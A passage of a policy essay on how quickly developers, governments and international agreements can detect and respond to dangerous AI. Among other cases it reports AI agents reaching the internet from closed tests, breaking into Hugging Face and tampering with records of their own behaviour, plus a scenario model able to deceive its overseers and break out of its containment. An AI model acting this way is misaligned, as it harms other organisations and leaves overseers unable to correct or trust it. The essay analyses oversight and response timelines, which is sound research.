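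OpenAI had prepared much of its response to customers' misuse in advance, but it got most of the time it needed to address the danger inside the company by pausing development. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, and the company said the work had caused great cost and delay to its research.

The stop was also partial. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model, but some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on the same day that it declared the safeguards good enough, four days after it restarted the large run. Astra was therefore never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially inadequate. It seems to me that the dates best fit a reading in which OpenAI treated Astra as Critical from the first day,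 before it was sure, and used the following weeks to check. A sceptic could say instead that OpenAI delayed the rating until it would have no consequences.

The threshold may also be too high to give much warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the Critical level for hacking "extremely high". GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, was rated only High, a lower level, so a model can evidently break into other companies' systems well before it counts as Critical.

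OpenAI may have changed who makes these judgements just before it had to make one. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both that report and OpenAI's denial, in which a spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for each type of risk reporting to the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking. The change evidently didn't slow the decision on Astra. It could matter more for a danger that falls between two teams' responsibilities, as the agents' message board did in May.

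### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to detect than hacking ability, which shows up in a test within days, because part of the threshold concerns the speed of progress. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is probably a large part of the reason. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

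On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on its observations of current ones.

A developer that acts on a forecast can start building safeguards much earlier than one that waits to confirm a capability. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this continues "for several months". If "several" means three, AI makes 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before OpenAI can confirm the sign. (OpenAI also has an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.) But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and a company has some freedom over when to make one.

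Anthropic may still have been late. In its review of the company's August risk report, METR concluded that the report had understated how much progress was accelerating. METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, in which case 118 days passed before Anthropic declared it. At twice the old pace, those 118 days would bring as much progress as nearly eight months did before, which is more than the whole buffer in the example above. The eight-month figure is closer to a worst case than an estimate.

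The declaration also has limited consequences and does not automatically trigger a pause. When Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on that model, and it asks the reviewers to publish within 30 days. Its planned safeguards include keeping records of all critical development work and having AI search them for problems.

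### Safeguards that take too long

Two months may be far too little time to respond. In October 2024 Anthropic was already building the safeguards it calls ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people using its models to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. In May 2025 it was still adjusting which attackers the security measures had to stop. If comparable safeguards took seven months after the alarm, a six-month buffer would be too short even at the old pace, unless the developer stopped development.

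Protection against theft could take even longer. RAND, an American think tank, defines five levels of security, the fourth of which is meant to withstand skilled state hackers. Anthropic thinks a developer whose AI automates research would probably need roughly that level. Google DeepMind's new standard for misuse risks, adopted in April 2026, is a strengthened version of the second level.

The companies try to address this by starting work before a test triggers the commitment. OpenAI says it did so for biology in June 2025, when it set out its planned safeguards as its models approached the High level. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its "moonshot" security projects, which explore unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. Each month of work done in advance shortens R by a month, which at double speed reduces the buffer needed by two months.

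Some dangers also leave more room for error than others. The critique of OpenAI's framework argues that misuse of a model on a company's own servers is relatively low-stakes, because small cases will probably come to light before large ones and the company can then withdraw the model. That seems fair for most crime but less so for a single biological attack. The argument doesn't apply to a stolen model, or to one that sabotages its developer from inside.

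Starting early wastes effort if the danger comes later than expected. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, the company decided that the level of this ability it had first considered didn't justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. If a model had reached that level sooner, Anthropic would have had to pause or adopt safeguards it now thinks unnecessary.

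### Rivals who keep going

Anthropic said its main reason for the February rewrite was that a pause stops only the developer that pauses. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model capable of automating research, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The pause can therefore last only as long as the lead, so a company that is two months ahead but needs seven months to put safeguards in place would resume five months before they were ready. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will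 soon have such a model has contained the risk, and it has not yet done the same. Both promises require it to know a great deal about other companies' secret projects, and it admits that it will often lack this information. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

OpenAI's rules let it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk against one another, standards could slip everywhere.

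In August, though, OpenAI stopped some of its work on its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to follow, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI still had one of the strongest public models in November. A leading company can apparently lose about three weeks and stay near the front, but that is little evidence about whether it could lose seven months and do the same.

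On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree to show that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not yet said where the first threshold is or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

### Thresholds that move

A company that sets its own threshold can change it as its models approach it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for its August risk report. It clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made progress much faster but other factors slowed it enough that the overall pace stayed constant or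 fell.

Anthropic replies that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace gives less reason to expect a runaway process. It concedes that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize". The distinction is sensible, but the timing of the rewrite makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the threshold or retreating from its commitment. Anthropic does publish every change with an explanation, and in February, before the rewrite, it warned that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the earlier threshold.

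OpenAI, by contrast, judged Astra in September 2026 by the definition of Critical that it had published in April 2025, even though it had good commercial reasons to find that definition too strict.

Vague wording can have the same effect as a changed threshold. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but a promise to consider something is hard to violate. The scores measure only written policies, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

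A developer could avoid much of this by making a safety case before each training run, regardless of test results. It would then not need early warning of the next threshold, though its case could still be wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

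## How quickly can governments learn of a danger and act on it?

A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI system has to hear about the danger, assess it, find a law that lets it intervene, issue an order and make the company comply. Officials mostly depend on AI companies to tell them what is happening internally, so the government's response time includes the time a company takes to detect the danger.

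### One warning in California

California, where OpenAI is based, has had an AI safety law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. But the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took up the case anyway. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he had opened an investigation by early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He also issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI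 agent hack* (2026) reports that he then sued, saying that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack.

| Event | Date (2026) | Days from OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI sees agents reaching the internet | About 26 May | 56 before |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 10 before |
| OpenAI announces that its agents did it | 21 July | 0 |
| State attorneys general write about earlier red flags | 3 August | 13 after |
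| News of California's investigation | 6 September | 47 after |
| News of California's lawsuit | 16 November | 118 after |

Between the announcement and the lawsuit, OpenAI paused some of its training, restarted its largest run and released Astra. Bonta's lawyers had to collect evidence that would stand up in court, so the time they took is not a fair measure of how fast California could move if people were dying. The lawsuit may make companies more careful in future, but it came far too late to stop a model.

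### The reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) sets a 72-hour deadline, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. A similar law in Illinois takes effect the same day.

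The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

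| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | The developer learns that its model was involved |
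| Does it apply to models used only inside a company? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful if the company never puts the model on the market |

Both state laws also require large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that California bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks. In New York, developers must say in an incident report whether internal use was involved, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Europe's rules are weaker here. Constantin points out that they may not cover the OpenAI model, then unreleased, that carried out most of the Hugging Face hack.

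The definitions probably matter more than the deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes definitions that closely follow California's. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

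- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If a model copied itself onto hidden computers but had not yet hurt anybody, the developer would have to report it only if the deception condition applied. That condition is open to interpretation. The Hugging Face agents tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour, but the state still said the hack fell below the threshold. The EU's Code suits this case better because its five-day deadline explicitly includes a model that copies out its own weights.

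### What a shorter deadline would change

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The less strict law that California later passed allows 15 days. Illinois has since chosen 72 hours, counted from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

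The table shows when a report would have been due if the behaviour of OpenAI's agents had been reportable from the beginning. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

| When the clock starts | Due within 72 hours | Due within 5 days | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents on the internet (about 26 May) | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| A security tool raises an alert (27 June) | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
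| OpenAI recognises its agents as the attackers (20 July) | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The choice of deadline matters only in the middle row, where the clock starts with the June alert. A 72-hour report would have reached officials eleven days before the break-in, while a 15-day report could have arrived the day after it. Starting the clock in May would have given officials at least a month's warning under any deadline. Starting it on 20 July would have been too late to prevent anything, and OpenAI told the public the next day anyway.

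New York's "reasonable belief" wording helps a little, because a company can't postpone the reporting deadline by putting off a formal decision, but it doesn't help if nobody has looked for evidence. Anthropic's records held evidence of its models' April break-ins for 12 to 16 weeks before anyone searched those records. Adding a 15-day deadline brings the total delay to 99 to 127 days, while a 72-hour deadline brings it to 87 to 115 days, which is only about a tenth shorter.

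Regular summaries could tell governments about dangers that never become incidents, but New York's are due only every three months. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, AI covers the second half of the capability range in about three months, so a summary sent when AI is halfway through that range might be the last one before takeoff ends.

### After the report arrives

New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The RAISE Act sets deadlines for the companies but none for the office to assess a report or respond. The office may share reports with other agencies, including the state attorney general. Starting in January 2028, it must also give the governor and legislature an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents. That report could help legislators improve the law, but it isn't suited to handling an emergency.

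The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California also relies on fines. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Fisher Phillips notes that SB 53 dropped that requirement. If an official in either state read a report and concluded that a company had to stop training a model immediately, these laws would not let the official order it to.

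In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the US government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters' reporting. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, so it was unclear whether a block would stay in place during a challenge. Blocking a release would also not address the danger from a model that is already dangerous inside the company.

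### How long a new law takes

Officials who lack the powers they need have to wait for a legislature to grant them. The RAISE Act will have taken almost 22 months from introduction to taking effect.

| Stage of the RAISE Act | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From introduction to passage | 5 March to June 2025 | About 3 months |
| From passage to the governor's first signature | June to 19 December 2025 | About 6 months |
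| From first signature to the final, amended version | 19 December 2025 to 27 March 2026 | 14 weeks |
| From the final version to taking effect | 27 March 2026 to 1 January 2027 | 40 weeks |

(The date of introduction comes from *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.)

The legislature was fairly quick. More than half of the 22 months came after the governor first signed the bill, and much of that was time for companies to prepare. Illinois also gave companies nearly six months. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the Illinois governor's signature to 6 July 2026, five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

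California moved faster with SB 53. The entry *California SB 53* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates the proposal to 7 January 2025 and enactment to 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025), just under 12 months after the proposal. But SB 53 was a second, weaker attempt, following SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Counting from that first bill, California took nearly 23 months to get a law into force.

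If a legislature introduced a bill on the first day of Gan's 18-month takeoff and took as long as New York did, the law would take effect nearly four months after takeoff ended. A law that took as long as SB 53 would take effect about six months before takeoff ended. But if legislators waited to introduce the bill until AI was a quarter of the way through the range, only seven months would remain, and even a law as quick as SB 53 would take effect almost five months after takeoff ended.

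Legislatures can move much faster after a shock. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. But the last quarter of the range takes less than 45 days in Gan's scenario. A law written in six weeks is also likely to be bad.

The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws seem to accept that government acts too slowly. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they call on the leading developers to immediately negotiate a framework for pacing AI development, with independent verification. Their reason is that AI will probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action", though they don't see the framework as a substitute for laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI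 had asked California to strengthen SB 53 about a week before the statement.

The modest laws that the states passed have a reasonable defence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can track. A rule that names a particular test may be out of date by the time it takes effect, while a duty to disclose is still useful. But transparency gains time only if someone who reads the disclosures can act on them.

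### Planning for an emergency

Governments prepare for hurricanes and epidemics by deciding beforehand who will do what. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to apply this approach to AI in the United States. They wrote scenarios for three threats: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they asked how the federal government would detect and respond to it, and looked for gaps.

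In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's previous model made its research two to three times as fast, and early estimates suggest that its new one makes it ten times as fast. Tests show that the new model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and can find flaws in the software that contains it. The company still uses the model to automate research because it fears that a less careful rival would otherwise overtake it. A few employees are extremely worried, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

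The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic is fairly close to the scenario's starting point. The scenario's worried employees are in much the same position as the OpenAI team that saw trouble in May, except that they need to reach people in government, which is probably harder.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, several of which would shorten a specific delay. To detect danger sooner, the government would regularly interview staff at AI companies, station auditors inside them, and run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. To decide sooner, it would set up an AI emergency unit, divide responsibilities clearly between agencies, and write plans with triggers agreed in advance. To act in time, it would hold regular drills and make companies protect their models' weights, since it can do much less once someone has stolen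 a model.

The hotline looks like the best value. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that discovers an imminent risk to life must tell an appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours, but a police force that receives such a call may have nobody who can judge whether it is serious. Drills would also be valuable because, although a written scenario can show that nobody is responsible for a decision, only a drill can measure how long the decision takes.

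### A year's progress in five weeks

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argued for preparing before the danger arrives. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress so much that advances that would have taken years take months or less. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, according to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026).

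The best-known figure in the paper is that a year's progress at today's pace could take about five weeks. The calculation starts when AI has fully automated AI research:

1. Better methods currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this as the length of the first doubling.
2. Each doubling improves the automated researchers as well, so the next one comes sooner. Based on estimates from three areas of AI research, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
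3. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A tenth of a year is about five weeks.

By the same arithmetic, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, so AI software could become twice as good between the discovery of a problem and the report.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain. Their model depends on the returns to research effort, a number that must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of them extend below 1, and progress would gradually fade if the true value were that low. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that better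 software alone could not produce an explosion. Large training runs can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of doublings every two weeks, though developers might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly.

The case for preparing early doesn't need the five-week figure to be right. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is progressing, which existing laws don't adequately require. They also suggest that governments consider:

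- conditions that a company must meet to continue development, possibly including a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period;
- procedures, worked out with companies and the operators of data centres, for pausing particular AI research workloads;
- emergency plans for a loss of control and other extreme scenarios;
- war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

A government can prepare a way to pause research without activating it, which answers the common objection that nobody knows enough yet to regulate.

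### The case against standing powers

A power that exists can also be misused. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that uses a badly designed mechanism to slow down every company except its favourite. They also warn that advanced AI could weaken the checks between branches of government, and an official who decides which company may continue would be well placed to exploit that. (Several of them work for companies that could win or lose from such decisions.)

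Emergency powers also tend to last. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Officials might also order a pause too early, on weak evidence, because people would blame them for a disaster but not for medicines that the pause delayed by a year. Similar worries about holding back California's AI industry contributed to the veto of SB 1047.

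False alarms are quite likely even if officials are careful. If they review the evidence every month and have a 2% chance each time of ordering a needless pause, the chance of at least one needless pause over five years is 70%. If each pause expires after two weeks unless a court extends it, officials would needlessly pause research for an average of about 17 days over the five years. OpenAI voluntarily held up its largest training run for longer than that in August 2026. False alarms would matter much more if pauses lasted until an official decided to lift them.

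An expiry date does less to prevent favouritism. A law could require officials to apply the same published test to every company above some level of capability, but rivals would still argue about who had met it. But a government without a standing power would probably improvise one in a crisis, and improvised powers are the most likely to lack an expiry date. The risk of misuse seems to me more a reason to write the powers carefully while there is time than a reason to go without them.

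### If the warning lasts days

Suppose officials already have the power to order a pause and need three days to assess a report and decide. The company then takes ten days to find and stop every version of the model, as OpenAI did in July. The response time begins when the company notices the danger.

| Deadline for the report | Time until the government decides (days) | Time until the last version is off (days) |
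|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 18 | 28 |
| 72 hours | 6 | 16 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 14 |

With three months of warning, any of these deadlines would work, as long as the company noticed within two months. With two weeks, only the 24-hour deadline would work, and it would leave no margin. With one week, none of them would work, and new legislation would fail in all three cases.

Better preparation could make part of this plan work. If the company could stop every version in a day, the response under the 24-hour deadline would take five days, which fits within a week. But if the government had only three days of warning, it would need all three to decide what to do.

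For warnings that short, the government would have to make its decision in advance. It could require companies to pause a model automatically when certain things happen, such as the model reaching the internet from a closed test, and to report afterwards. Officials would then decide whether the model could restart. It would stay off while they decided, even if that took three weeks and the company lost three weeks of work. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step towards this, though nobody outside the company can enforce it.

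## How long would countries have to catch a rival breaking an agreement?

A government with the power to pause its own AI companies may choose not to, because a rival country could carry on and take the lead. An international agreement removes this worry only if each side could detect a violation in time. Nuclear inspectors face a similar task and have worked to explicit deadlines for decades.

### The nuclear deadlines

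The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that countries do not divert material into weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", the amount of material with which it can't rule out that a country could make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). It then estimates the "conversion time", which is how long the country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb.

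The table sets the conversion times in the IAEA's safeguards glossary beside the agency's traditional goals for detecting a diversion.

| Material diverted | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
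| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that the time inspectors take to detect missing nuclear material should roughly match the time a country needs to convert it into bomb parts. But every detection goal is at or above the top of the range of estimated conversion times. The goal for uranium metal is one month, and inspectors who took that long could be about three weeks too late to stop a country from making the parts.

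The conversion times are cautious. They are for a country that has already built the facilities, tested the process on substitute materials and made all the non-nuclear parts, and they leave out transport and final assembly. But the goals cover only the detection lag. Gan cites a 1989 American government paper on verifying START, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, which named two further requirements. Someone had to judge whether the cheating mattered strategically, which corresponds to the decision lag, and countermeasures had to be available in time, which corresponds to the action lag.

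Countries may be able to tolerate discovering a nuclear violation late, because a rival with the parts for one bomb can't yet defeat them, whereas a rival that built superintelligence first might be able to.

AI has no settled equivalent of these deadlines. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1970, but the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve, and nobody knows how much is needed today. The conversion time also depends on how many chips the cheater has.

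### A ban on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

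The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also bans groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

These limits are amounts of computation, but a rough calculation converts them into times. Suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's peak speed in low-precision arithmetic.

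| Chips | Time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Breaking the limit with a small hidden group of chips would take years, but the operator of a large data centre could do it in an afternoon, so inspectors would need to be there already.

Breaking the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took four to five times as much computation as the limit allows, so a cheater would have to go far beyond it to get anything new. Better methods would shrink that safety buffer. If training efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use, then after 18 months a cheater would need only a sixteenth of the computation for the same result, and the 12 days in the table would become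 about 17 hours. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, which is harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

Scher and colleagues thought that their proposal would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not yet exist. They also warned that verification could become harder the longer countries waited, as chips spread and methods improved.

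### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. Its proposal, Plan A, would let AI development continue under joint control. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement. The United States and China instead make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

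The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

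On that estimate, the other side would have years to find a hidden project. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, still puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20%. A colleague's median estimate is that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. A passage that a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A* gives the range as 0.1% to 1.4%, and defines these as the amounts China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might well have ambiguous evidence much earlier, and would have to decide whether to abandon the deal because of it.

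The deal could also fail without any secret project. The same co-author cites a 50% chance that it would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 7% a year, or 29% over the five-year pause. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties lasted decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

### Cheating with declared chips

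A country could also break the deal with its declared chips, which would be much faster. Plan A holds back software but lets the two countries build far more computing power, because chips are easier to guard than ideas and the extra power can run safer but less efficient kinds of AI. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the new chips to flammable material piled around a fire.

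His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own figures, in which computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The last column applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal breaks | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
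|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

The AI Futures Project planned for this problem. Under its plan, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one side cheated, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the data centres.

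If the victim needs two days to detect the cheating, three to decide and one to destroy the cheater's data centres, in 2033 it would finish with over a week to spare. In 2040 the intelligence explosion would be over before anyone noticed it. The cheater could also copy its models elsewhere before the attack.

Davidson worries most about whether a country would decide to carry out the planned response to cheating. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, both countries would lose their data centres. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, since the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly, and China would expect the United States to do the same to it. Davidson thinks most of the physical economy would be gone by then. A president who had inherited the deal and was less worried about AI might prefer to race.

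He suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would nearly eliminate the decision lag, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year adds up to about 10% over ten years.

Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly, since countries could add chips later but would be reluctant to destroy them. This would slow any intelligence explosion, but software advances can leak to hidden projects. A Plan A co-author estimates that a hidden project could use 38% of all progress if companies had to publish their research methods, compared with 7% under the tightest security. But the tightest security would keep the public and most outside experts from seeing what the companies were doing.

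### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat alone may stop it. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking a data centre. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

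The sabotage has to be preemptive, so a state must detect its rival's bid while it can still disrupt it. How early that is depends on how far the state is willing to let AI advance. In the 18-month takeoff, suppose the state needs one month to confirm what it has seen and another to decide and attack. To stop its rival before AI is halfway through the capability range, it needs a detectable sign by month 13, when AI has covered about a third of the range. If it is willing to wait until a month before the end, it needs the sign by month 15. Attacking on suspicion alone would save a month but might start a war over a harmless project.

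Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists objections from researchers at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from the organisation Hendrycks directs, describes measures that address several of these objections.

- *Rivals may not see the bid.* The newsletter calls for transparency about AI infrastructure. That would help rivals to find data centres, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. Telling the difference would probably take inspectors or spies.
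- *Nobody knows where the red line is.* The newsletter calls for clear escalation protocols. Writing one would be hard, since even a company with full access to its own models may take months to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic may have done in 2026.
- *An attack could escalate into war.* The newsletter suggests building data centres away from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people. This makes an attack less terrible, and for the same reason more tempting.
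- *AI is not like nuclear weapons.* Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, on the basis of intelligence about what a rival might soon be able to do.

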